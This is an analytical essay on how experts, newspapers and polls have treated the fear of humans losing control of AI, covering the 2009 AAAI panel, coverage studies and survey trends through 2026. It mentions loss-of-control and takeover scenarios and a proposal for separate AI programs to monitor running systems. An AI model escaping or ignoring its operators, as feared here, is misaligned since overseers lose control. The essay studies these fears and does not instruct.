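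Doug Blank, of Bryn Mawr College, went furthest. Blank wrote that most robots could not even recognise that something was a person, the easiest concept the laws required. A robot that did understand people, harm and intentions would probably not be following simple rules. Its behaviour would emerge from many lower-level systems, and engineers could not write a law into it because they would not know its internal language, just as surgeons can't operate on a brain to make someone law-abiding. Blank offered this as a reason the laws were impractical, but it is also a reason to worry, because if Blank was right, engineers might build an advanced robot without knowing how to make it safe.

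Only Aaron Sloman, of the University of Birmingham, responded directly to the public's fear. He told journalists that intelligent machines could hardly treat people worse than people already treat each other, and that more intelligent machines would be less likely to act out of greed, nationalism or cruelty. He thought that applying Asimov's laws of robotics to robots with minds like ours would be "a form of racialism or speciesism". He also expected most threats from robots in the foreseeable future to be tiny compared with those from nuclear plants or dams, partly because AI was so hard to develop.

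A machine might well lack greed and cruelty, but it can still hurt people while pursuing some other goal. Sloman gave no reason why intelligence alone would make a machine care about people. MosesJones, who preferred a sentient machine to any living politician, had made a similar assumption on Slashdot.

McCauley drew on these replies in a 2007 paper on the laws. McCauley argued against the idea of a robot rebellion and treated public fear as a misconception that researchers should help to correct. But McCauley also suggested ways to build safety constraints into robots and called on roboticists to take personal responsibility for what they made, on the model of the Hippocratic Oath.

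Other roboticists wanted better laws. In *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, Singer (2009) reported that Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, could not build Asimov's laws into robots. Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three replacements the same year, as Brown describes. The first makes the people who deploy a robot responsible for meeting high safety and ethical standards. The second requires a robot to obey appropriate commands from a limited number of people, which would resolve the case of the two children and the broom. The third lets a robot protect itself only after it has handed control of its task to a human. These laws suit a robot bus better than a machine more intelligent than people, but they do specify who should be in charge.

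The Singularity Institute and the roboticists agreed that nobody knew how to program a robot not to cause harm. The institute concluded that people should start working on the problem at once, while several of the roboticists stressed how far off such robots were. Both could be right, and the dispute depends on whether someone could build a very capable machine before solving the problem of harm. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought that making machines reasonably intelligent was so difficult that making them friendly would be relatively easy. Safety advocates thought friendliness was the harder problem, since a machine can cause harm without understanding it.

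### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. In 2008 its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He explained why in a 2009 New York Times article, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, though the headline hardly matched the panel's conclusions. "Technologists are replacing religion," Horvitz said, comparing their ideas to the Rapture. He said that with so many people worried about intelligent machines, the field would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement.

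Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including the chairs. They included Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team whose driverless car won a 2005 desert race; Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning; Margaret Boden, a leading philosopher of AI; and Andrew Ng, who would soon help bring neural networks into use at Google. Nobody from the Singularity Institute was a member, although the panel's tasks included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences".

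After months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. On 15 July, six members presented highlights in a one-hour session at a conference in Pasadena, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009). The chairs published an interim report in August.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes a subgroup, chaired by David McAllester, that dealt with lay people's fears. The subgroup found that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to "dwell on radical long-term outcomes" and overlook the practical opportunities and problems of AI. The panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent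 systems". So the subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists were comfortable, and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

But the panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify everything a complex system might do, to reduce surprises. Verification goes beyond testing, which only shows how a program behaved in the cases someone tried. A proof can show that the program will never do a certain thing in any case the proof covers. Some members wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and study how likely it was.

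Two other subgroups considered nearer problems, including how machines could explain their reasoning or pass control smoothly back to a person, systems that act as if they had feelings, and who is liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw. Many of these topics have since become familiar. The researchers also took misuse seriously, though no one on the panel yet knew of a case. According to The New York Times, they asked what a criminal could do with a speech program that passed for human. Mitchell told the paper that he had arrived very optimistic and had thought Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, but the meeting made him want to speak out, especially about the vast amounts of personal data being collected by companies and others.

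### Were the panel's reasons good ones in 2009?

Horvitz and Selman were calm mainly because AI was progressing slowly. In 1975 biologists had just learned to modify genes and had halted some of their own experiments, but AI researchers called their own progress "somewhat disappointing". That description was fair. About five years later, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that robots at the time could not really see or hear, and that even Thrun's prize-winning car "drove around 'blind'".

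Slow progress is a good reason to think that dangerous machines are not close, but a much weaker reason to think that they will never arrive. The interim report doesn't separate these two claims. It calls radical outcomes unlikely without giving a probability or a date. AI researchers had also been wrong about the pace of progress before. If they had expected too much, that was some reason to expect less, but also a reason to trust experts' forecasts less, whether they predicted fast or slow progress.

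Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, changed the field soon afterwards. Selman noted that its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s and needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work. Many researchers had given up on neural networks and the field did not foresee the advance, so the panel can't be blamed for missing it. But the growth of computing power was well known. Slashdot readers had based arguments on it in 2000, and in 2009 Ng's own group showed that graphics chips could train large neural networks much faster than ordinary processors. The panel had good grounds for saying that nobody knew when machines would become far more capable, but weaker grounds for advising scientists to tell the public that loss of control was unlikely.

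The request for research makes that advice look even odder. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before estimating its likelihood, they could hardly be confident that the likelihood was low. A panel member might have answered that people who make an extraordinary prediction should define it, and that scientists may doubt a vague claim until then. That is a reasonable rule for scientific debate, but it is not enough to reassure the public.

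The panel also had little evidence for its picture of the public. Horvitz and Selman cite no survey, and their evidence that non-experts felt a sense of urgency is Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of the same name. Kurzweil's readers probably had more in common with the Extropians than with the BBC News readers who found robot rights a distraction.

### The missing argument

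Safety advocates objected that the interim report stated the scientists' comfort without giving reasons for it. One of them emailed McAllester to ask whether the panel had made any progress in sharing its reasoning. McAllester replied that many members had supported the wording, but that he thought people should not dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction within the next few decades. He added that he was doing his best to bring one about. Horvitz also later admitted to mixed feelings about the singularity. The report's phrase "overall comfort" had therefore left out some disagreement, including that of the person in charge of the subject.

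The objection is right about the interim report, apart from its remarks on slow progress. The chairs had presented the report as a summary, with a final report to follow. In 2012 a scholarly book on the singularity reprinted the interim report as Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The final report had still not appeared, and AAAI's page on the panel doesn't list one today. In a response printed with the chapter, the researcher Itamar Arel wrote that a breakthrough might come in the "not so distant future", named deep learning as a promising approach, and warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove a historic mistake. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who had popularised the singularity, was friendlier to the panel and praised its emphasis on collaboration between people and machines.

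The advocates had not made their own argument easy to check either. A critic told Yudkowsky that he had not set out his main reasons in a short paper for a standard journal, or asked the AI researchers for theirs. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect senior researchers to pay attention to him, but would take the time to organise his writings if Horvitz came to him with questions.

Selman's later account suggests that Yudkowsky had judged his chances correctly. Selman recalled that the panel had found warnings about risk, which came from outside AI, "too alarmist". By the time he wrote this, prominent scientists had begun to issue their own warnings, and a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about the pace of progress, though they had no consensus on what to do. Selman favoured building safeguards into AI systems, either by proving limits on their behaviour or by having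 separate AI programs monitor them as they ran.

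## How has newspaper coverage of losing control of AI changed?

Horvitz and Selman cited no survey when they described the public's fears in 2009, but Horvitz later looked for evidence in newspapers. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) examined thirty years of *The New York Times* and found that the share of its AI articles mentioning loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s.

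### Thirty years of one newspaper

They started with every article the paper published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than three million. They then searched for "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "robot", which left about 8,000 paragraphs. They used paragraphs because people judging a whole article tend to miss the relevant passage, and a single sentence may not make sense alone.

They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 15 cents a time to judge the paragraphs. Three people read each one, rated how closely it concerned AI and how hopeful it was about AI's future, and ticked any of 15 listed hopes and concerns that it contained. One concern was that humans lose control of powerful AI systems. The examples given were *Ex Machina*, a film about a robot that escapes from its maker, and Skynet, the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator*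 films.

Fast and Horvitz counted an article if at least one reader had applied the label to at least one of its paragraphs. They divided each year's count by the total number of AI articles that year, so that growth in AI coverage alone would not look like growing fear.

The number of newspaper articles about AI rose sharply from late 2009. The share mentioning loss of control also tripled compared with the 1980s, so a regular reader would have come across the idea far more than three times as often. Yet optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years. These results are compatible because a concern can become three times as common and still appear in only a minority of articles.

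### How much can 231 mentions show?

The raters found 231 mentions of loss of control, fewer than eight a year. Some of those must be mistakes, because the one-vote rule lets a single careless rater label a paragraph. Fast and Horvitz tested the rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, and found that 81% of the labelled paragraphs expressed it, a figure called precision. If the loss-of-control labels had the same precision, about 187 of the 231 would be correct.

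A stricter rule requiring two votes removed every mistake from the military label, but it also discarded 41% of the genuine mentions. For loss of control, it would have left about 110 paragraphs to cover thirty years, which is probably why Fast and Horvitz chose the looser rule.

The mistakes affect the total more than the trend. If a fifth of the labels are wrong in every period, the earlier and later figures fall by the same proportion, and coverage still triples. The rise would be smaller only if the mistakes were concentrated in recent years. If, for example, 150 of the 231 mentions were recent and included all 44 mistakes, the recent figure would fall by 29%, and the threefold rise would become roughly twofold. If the mistakes were concentrated in the 1980s, the true rise would be larger than reported.

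However, the 81% may not apply to mentions of losing control. A robot soldier is easy to recognise, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether a program that surprises its users is out of control. Fast and Horvitz also checked only paragraphs that at least one rater had ticked, so nobody knows how many mentions all three raters missed.

A bigger weakness is that the 1980s baseline probably consists of only a handful of paragraphs, because AI was a much rarer subject then. If there were ten, for example, finding six instead would have made the rise fivefold, and finding fourteen would have made it about twofold. Loss of control very probably did become a more common subject, but "more than triple" is a rough estimate.

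An article can also mention loss of control without warning about it. Fast and Horvitz quote a passage from the newspaper's 2009 report on the AAAI panel. The report called the scientists "impressed and alarmed", but the panel was sceptical about large-scale loss of control. An article in which experts play down the danger can therefore add to the count of articles that raise it.

Fast and Horvitz treated the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion. To test this, they trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit that mentioned artificial intelligence between 2010 and 2015. The share of posts about loss of control changed in a similar way to the newspaper's coverage, which is some evidence that journalists were not alone in this fear. But Reddit users often discuss the news, so they may have been reacting to the same articles. The test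 also doesn't go back to the 1980s.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Several later studies measured the general tone of AI coverage, which is a poor guide to any single fear, and their results conflict. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites one study that found newspapers gradually became more negative during the 2010s and another that found no negative bias.

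Their own study compares the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles about AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. They left out *The New York Times* because it charges for access, so their results can't simply extend Fast and Horvitz's trend. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842.

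A program sorted the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI by the kind of situation they described, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related sentence rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it. Two raters then read 200 of these sentences from each period. The proportion presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% according to the first rater, and from 31% to 67.5% according to the second. The proportion describing AI as protecting people from some other danger fell sharply from more than a quarter.

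Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the change mainly to specific uses of AI, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams, and to a lesser extent to vague warnings. The counts in their appendix only partly support this.

| Danger from AI | First rater, before | First rater, after | Second rater, before | Second rater, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 23 | 33 | 21 | 35 |
| Job losses | 6 | 11 | 5 | 16 |
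| Crime and cheating | 9 | 17 | 4 | 16 |
| Particular reported cases | 6 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Broad or unspecified | 26 | 56 | 32 | 61 |
| All | 70 | 128 | 62 | 135 |

The number of sentences about crime and cheating rose by 8 in the first rater's count and 12 in the second's, slightly less than the number about existential risk, which rose by 10 and 14. Sentences about broad or unspecified dangers rose by about 30 in both counts. The paper's explanation fits better if "specific uses" also covers job losses and particular cases, which brings the increase to 18 and 30. Existential risk came up more often, but mentions of other dangers grew faster, so its share of the sentences presenting AI as dangerous fell from about a third to about a quarter. These numbers are small, and the increase in existential risk in the first rater's count could easily be due to chance.

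The category also doesn't match loss of control exactly, because a sentence can mention extinction without explaining how it would happen. The large group of unspecified dangers may include some fears about control. The number of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence rose from 15 to 100, but their share of the total stayed at about 1.9%.

Researchers' warnings in the spring of 2023 may explain part of the change, since sentences where someone gives a warning became three times as common. The earlier and later samples also partly reflect different mixes of outlets, as only about 1% of the Fox News articles came from before the release.

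*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) comes closer to measuring fears about control. It scored 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers on how far they presented AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. The average score rose by about 11% after ChatGPT's release, but the increase came from regional papers, and scores fell in national ones. This is only an indirect measure of fears about control, because an AI system can be autonomous and still obey a command to stop. But the fall in national papers is a reason not to assume that the whole press became more alarmed about losing control of AI.

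### Opinion pages in Sweden

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. The search found 318 articles, of which 74 were really about AI. Three academics split up the 74 and classified each article's main argument as being about a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete problems such as racial bias in facial recognition. Long-term risks were hypothetical or existential, as in an article that accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

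They classed 31 articles as being about short-term risks, 11 as being about long-term risks and 32 as having no central argument about risk. All three groups grew after ChatGPT's release, the short-term group most and the long-term group more modestly. This agrees with the findings for English-language news sites, where coverage of existential risk also grew more slowly than coverage of other dangers. Dividing risks by time is awkward for studying loss of control, though, because an AI agent that ignores its operators could be a concrete problem as well as a hypothetical one.

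Academics wrote or co-wrote 10 of the 11 long-term articles, and politicians and campaigning organisations wrote none. Computer scientists wrote many of the short-term articles but none of the long-term ones. One mathematician wrote four of the 11. With so few articles, one persistent professor can look like a trend, and the opinion pages are weak evidence of what Swedes without a university post were worried about.

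### Coverage in more recent studies

Recent studies of the news usually put loss of control into a broader category. In the most useful of these, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used a language model to find and classify the harms in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported some harm, 7.24% mentioned existential risks, a category that included loss of control and AI acting against human interests, and 50.6% mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and election fakes.

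That 7.24% is about 1,180 articles, or under 3% of all 42,853 AI articles in the sample. The figure is rough because the model put about 15% of a test sample in plainly wrong categories, and because some cases of lost control were put in other categories. For example, the researchers counted a warning about losing control of the financial system as a societal risk. They also combined nearly three years of articles, so the figure shows how prominent the subject was but not whether it was growing.

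The same team divided American outlets by political leaning in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). About 20% of the American articles reporting harms mentioned safety failures and limitations. Within this category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control over civilisation, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable chatbots and guardrails that users could easily break. Over-reliance and loss of human agency, which are closer to the over-dependence that Kaczynski described, received the least coverage of any group of risks across the six countries in the study.

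An alarming article may also reflect a newspaper's usual tone. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to identify the morals of news stories from North America, China, India and the Middle East between 2022 and 2024. They found that North American articles about AI were the most likely to convey caution. But their models also estimated that 41% of North American articles on other subjects were negative in tone, compared with 33% of those about AI. The gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15 percentage points to 5 when Piper and Pearman allowed for tone.

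Headlines remained mostly neutral or favourable. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* classes 18.3% of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025 as positive and 5.1% as negative. As in Fast and Horvitz's data, there was more hopeful coverage than gloomy coverage, even though specific fears had become more common.

### Does coverage lead opinion or follow it?

The best test of whether coverage changes people's views is about ChatGPT, not loss of control. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) surveyed a panel of Dutch adults four times during 2023. They asked which newspapers and news sites each person used and matched the answers to 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from those outlets. This let them check whether people who had seen more coverage, or more negative coverage, later changed their views.

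Coverage helped people learn about ChatGPT. Among those who hadn't heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54% of people with fairly high exposure to the news would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of those with fairly low exposure. But exposure to negative articles had no detectable effect on whether people expected ChatGPT to make society better or worse. On average, their expectations became slightly more positive.

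This was a mild test, because Dutch coverage of ChatGPT didn't become more negative during the year. Sustained coverage of machines escaping control might have had more effect. The researchers also knew only which outlets people said they used, not which articles they had read.

Framing experiments, which show people different descriptions of AI, have found effects on their opinions. In one described by Biały and colleagues, people who saw AI presented as progress became more supportive of policies related to it, while those who saw it presented as a risk became less supportive. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether apocalyptic warnings distract people from AI's present harms and found that they do not, the University of Zurich reported in 2025. Such experiments show that a description can influence people shortly after they read it, but not that newspapers caused a lasting change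 in what the public believes.

Coverage and opinion can also move in opposite directions. The media-monitoring company CARMA found that public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30% between 2025 and 2026, while its measure of trust in news coverage fell from 35% to 26% (Marketing-Interactive, *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds*). This is weak evidence, since the rise is small and trust in AI is much broader than fear of losing control, but it is another reason not to infer public opinion from news coverage.

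None of these studies tests whether editors print more about runaway AI because their readers are already worried. To test this, a researcher would need to survey the same people repeatedly about loss of control, count articles on the subject over the same months, and see whether worry or coverage changed first.

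## Are more people worried that AI could threaten humanity?

In spring 2015, Monmouth University asked 1,005 American adults how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 44% were very or somewhat worried. In late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, it asked 805 adults the same question, and 55% were worried. Because the wording was identical and the samples were comparable, these polls are the best evidence that the fear has spread.

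The question doesn't mention loss of control. People could answer "very worried" whether they expect a dictator to wipe out humanity with AI weapons or expect the weapons to act on their own. Pollsters have rarely repeated a question about loss of control, so fear for humanity's survival has to serve as a proxy for fear of losing control.

Most of the change was at the two ends of the scale. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%, and the share who were not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%, while the shares giving the two middle answers hardly changed. Different people answered each time, so the results don't show how individuals' views changed. Many people each moving one step towards worry could produce this pattern, without anyone going from not at all worried to very worried.

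### Could the rise be chance?

The standard error of a result measures how much it typically varies from one random sample to the next. For the gap between Monmouth's two percentages, it is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 1,005 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 805) ≈ 0.0235,

or 2.35 percentage points. The 11-point rise is 4.7 times as large. Statisticians usually call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that big only about one time in twenty. Chance would produce a gap of 4.7 standard errors about three times in a million.

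That calculation ignores weighting. Monmouth's published margin of error for 2023 accounts for weighting and is 5.7 points, compared with 3.45 from the simple formula. The square of their ratio is the design effect, about 2.7, so the 805 interviews were about as precise as 300 from a simple random sample. For 2015, Monmouth published only the unadjusted margin, 3.1 points.

If the 2015 poll had the same design effect, the standard error of the rise grows to about 3.9 points. The rise is then 2.8 standard errors, and a change that large would appear by chance about one time in 200 if opinion had not changed. The rise is still statistically significant, but its size is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points. The 2015 design effect would have to exceed nine for the rise to lose significance, which would be extraordinary for a poll of this kind.

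### What else changed between the two polls?

A significant difference can still come from a change in how the pollster ran the survey. Monmouth's interviewers reached 70% of respondents on landlines in 2015, but only 35% in 2023. Monmouth weighted both samples by education, age and several other characteristics, which should remove most of the effect. Weighting by education is especially important because in 2015, 54% of people with no more than a high school education were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. That gap is more than twice as large as the overall rise, so without weighting, a poll with too many or too few graduates could easily create a false trend.

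The 2023 interviewers also asked several new questions just before the one about survival, including questions about ChatGPT, students who cheat with it, and whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way another agency regulates medicines. These questions may have made people think of danger.

The polling company YouGov tested something similar that April. It had asked Americans how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, straight after a question that mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After critics complained online, YouGov repeated the poll without the warning, listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Both times, 46% said they were concerned. The effects of these changes might have cancelled out, but the result is some reason to think that the order of Monmouth's questions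 didn't produce the whole rise.

People's growing reliance on technology should, by itself, have reduced worry. In 2015, 36% of people who relied heavily on technology were worried, compared with 56% of those who didn't rely on it at all. By 2023, the share relying on it "a great deal" had grown from 37% to 47%. If each group had stayed as worried as it was in 2015, this shift would have lowered the overall share who were worried by nearly two percentage points.

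The share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI also nearly tripled, from 12% to 35%. But in both years these people were about as worried as everyone else, so greater awareness of AI doesn't explain the rise by itself.

### Good and harm since 1987

Monmouth also repeated a question from 1987, when the research company Cambridge Reports asked Americans what effect AI would have on society as a whole if computer scientists "really were able to develop" it.

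| Expected effect on society | 1987 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| About equal | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |

The share of people expecting more harm than good has barely changed in 36 years. The share expecting more good than harm fell by half, but nearly all of that drop had happened by 2015. Answers to Monmouth's questions about jobs and the quality of life were just as steady. In 2015, 72% thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy, compared with 73% in 2023.

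These flat results make the rise in fear for humanity's survival more credible. If the 2023 sample had just included more pessimists, its respondents would probably also have expected more harm to society and jobs. Americans seem to have become more worried about one extreme outcome without changing their overall view of AI. A person can expect AI to do as much good as harm in ordinary life and still fear that it might one day kill everyone.

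But a question can keep the same wording and still change in meaning. The words "really were able to" must have sounded odd to a respondent in 2023 who had used ChatGPT.

Views on some narrower questions have changed more recently. In March 2026, 64% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, up from 54% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). *What does the public think about AI*, a review of many surveys, reports mixed evidence on whether people are becoming more negative about AI in general.

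### The gap in the 2000s

Neither AI Impacts' collection of American polls nor Monmouth's comparisons with earlier results includes a national survey from the 2000s about losing control of machines, although one may survive in an archive. The nearest substitutes are two surveys by students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, neither of which used a national sample. *Artificial Intelligence Through the Eyes of the Public*, by Dodd, Grant and Seruwagi, describes the first, which an earlier group of students conducted in 2002. About 70% of the respondents were male. Most respondents thought that robots replacing human beings might cause problems, though "replacing" could mean taking people's jobs or taking their place on Earth. In the second survey, part of a project begun in 2010, Dodd and colleagues asked people whether the promises of AI scared them.

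Without a figure from that decade, nobody can tell whether the 44% in 2015 was a rise or a fall from an earlier peak around the time of *I, Robot*. The 2015 poll also came soon after Hawking and Musk's warnings and weeks after the researchers' open letter, so worry may have been temporarily high. If so, the underlying rise by 2023 was larger than 11 points.

### Worrying about a disaster and expecting one

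There is even less evidence from outside the United States. In March 2016, the British Science Association published a survey in which 36% of the British public believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Monmouth's figure from the previous year was higher, at 44%, but it counted people who were worried that AI might be a threat rather than people who believed that it was, so the difference doesn't show that the British were less worried.

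Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) asked about expectations instead. In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the report about machines that could do almost every economically important job better than a typical person. The survey asked respondents to suppose that such machines could exist one day and to choose their likely long-run effect on humanity. Twelve percent chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction, and 22% chose "on balance bad". Another 26% chose one of the two good outcomes, and 18% didn't know.

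The 12% is the share of people who thought the extremely bad outcome was the most likely one. It is easy to mistake for a probability, especially because Zhang and Dafoe compare it with a survey in which AI researchers gave that outcome an average chance of 9%. Someone who gave extinction a 20% chance and great benefits a 60% chance would be more pessimistic than the average researcher, but would presumably have picked a good outcome and so not be counted in the 12%.

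Answers to later questions about likelihood varied widely with the details of the question. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 22% of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. The same month, YouGov asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and 44% considered it at least somewhat likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June 2026, the magazine The Argument found that about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. That result is close to Rethink Priorities' estimate but far below YouGov's, so it can't establish a trend.

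### YouGov's question since 2023

The best polling series since ChatGPT's release began on 3 April 2023, when YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). YouGov has since repeated the question several times.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
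|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell for more than a year and a half after the first poll, even as AI systems became more capable and more people used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the low point, from a sample of 1,110 people. The ten-point drop is far too large for sampling error to explain. The 2023 figures may have been high because prominent people were issuing warnings that spring, or people may have grown used to chatbots by using them for harmless tasks such as writing emails.

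The recovery in 2025 is less certain. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of 4 points for its March poll of 1,132 people. If the June poll had a similar margin, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is about 5.7 points, so the six-point rise is only just statistically significant.

General feelings about AI changed even less over this period. When YouGov asked people in March 2025 to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% chose "concerned". YouGov (2026) found the same percentages in early April 2026.

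In the latest figures, from September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned that AI could end the human race, up from 42% in 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up between a quarter and a third of adults, the rise among them adds five or six points to the national figure. Unless moderates became much less concerned, more Americans are worried now than in 2023.

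YouGov's question is ambiguous. Some people may hear it as asking whether the danger is likely enough to worry about, and others as asking how bad it would be. Almost anyone could call the end of the human race concerning in the second sense. In the April 2023 poll, 25% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. In the same poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than the 46% concerned about extinction by AI. Those last two figures are inconsistent, since extinction by AI is one form of human extinction, but naming a vivid cause seems to make concern easier to express. The trend across polls is more reliable than the level of concern in any one of them, because these problems affected every poll in the series.

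### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, when the leaders of AI companies publicly called for development to slow down. Quinnipiac University Poll found the highest level of concern about extinction, in a national survey of adults published on 30 September. In that survey, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which add up to the 73% quoted at the start. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

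*Politico* had published its own poll two weeks earlier. The research company Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called this almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% thought the risk very small or non-existent. Landymore's headline overstates the result, because Public First asked people to judge a risk, and many people accept moderate risks without being terrified.

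Public First also asked the March 2023 question to which the median answer was a 1% risk of extinction. The two polls can't be compared directly to measure how much opinion changed, because respondents chose among numbers in 2023 and adjectives in 2026, and nobody knows what number a given person would attach to "moderate".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (18 September 2026) comes closest to measuring worry about loss of control. Most Americans in its poll worried that AI models would "act on their own to harm people". However, a system could do this without threatening everybody, and the people in charge might still be able to switch it off afterwards.

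The Annenberg Public Policy Center didn't ask about survival in its two surveys earlier in 2026, but unlike the other pollsters, it questioned mostly the same people twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years was 42% in the first survey and 39% in the second, a change well within the margin of error. So general pessimism about AI was not growing in the first half of 2026. Quinnipiac's question on whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives also produced much the same result in September as in March, with 53% expecting more harm.

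### Why 73% doesn't follow 55%

Polls put the share of respondents who feared for humanity's survival at 44% in 2015, 55% in 2023 and 73% in 2026, though it would be misleading to chart the last two figures as a rise. The 18-point gap would pass any significance test, but that would only rule out chance as the explanation. It wouldn't show that the two polls measured the same thing.

Monmouth asked how worried people were, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were, and people may admit to concern more easily than to worry. Monmouth asked about machines that could "eventually" pose a threat. Quinnipiac asked about future systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, so someone who thinks the chance is tiny can still honestly say "somewhat concerned". The two pollsters also asked different questions beforehand.

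In two other pairs of polls, reasonable questions about the same danger produced results nine or ten points apart, which gives an idea of how much such details matter. In early 2023, Monmouth found 55% and YouGov 46%, about ten weeks apart. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73% and *Politico* 63%.

Part of the difference may come from how pollsters treat people who have no opinion. Monmouth University recorded "don't know" only if someone volunteered it, and almost nobody did. YouGov's online respondents could choose an unsure option, and 13% did in April 2023. Without them, YouGov's 46% becomes 53%, close to Monmouth's result. In the *Politico* poll, about 15% of answers fall outside the published categories. If those people were unsure, excluding them raises the share who saw at least a moderate risk to 74%, close to Quinnipiac's result. This match may be partly luck, since seeing a moderate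 risk differs from being somewhat concerned. Still, it suggests that worry has risen since 2023.

But the rise is probably much smaller than 18 points. In YouGov polls that kept the same wording, concern rose 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 and did not rise among conservatives. Concern could have risen 18 points nationally only if it rose much more among moderates than among liberals, which is hard to believe. To find out, a pollster would need to repeat Monmouth's 2015 question by telephone, in the same words.

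### Who became more worried?

Polls differ on which age groups worry most. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 61% of people aged 55 and over worried that AI could threaten the human race, compared with 46% of those under 35. The figures in 2015 were 49% and 42%, and the rise was largest among people over 35. In April 2023, YouGov found more worry among the young, with 60% of adults under 30 concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

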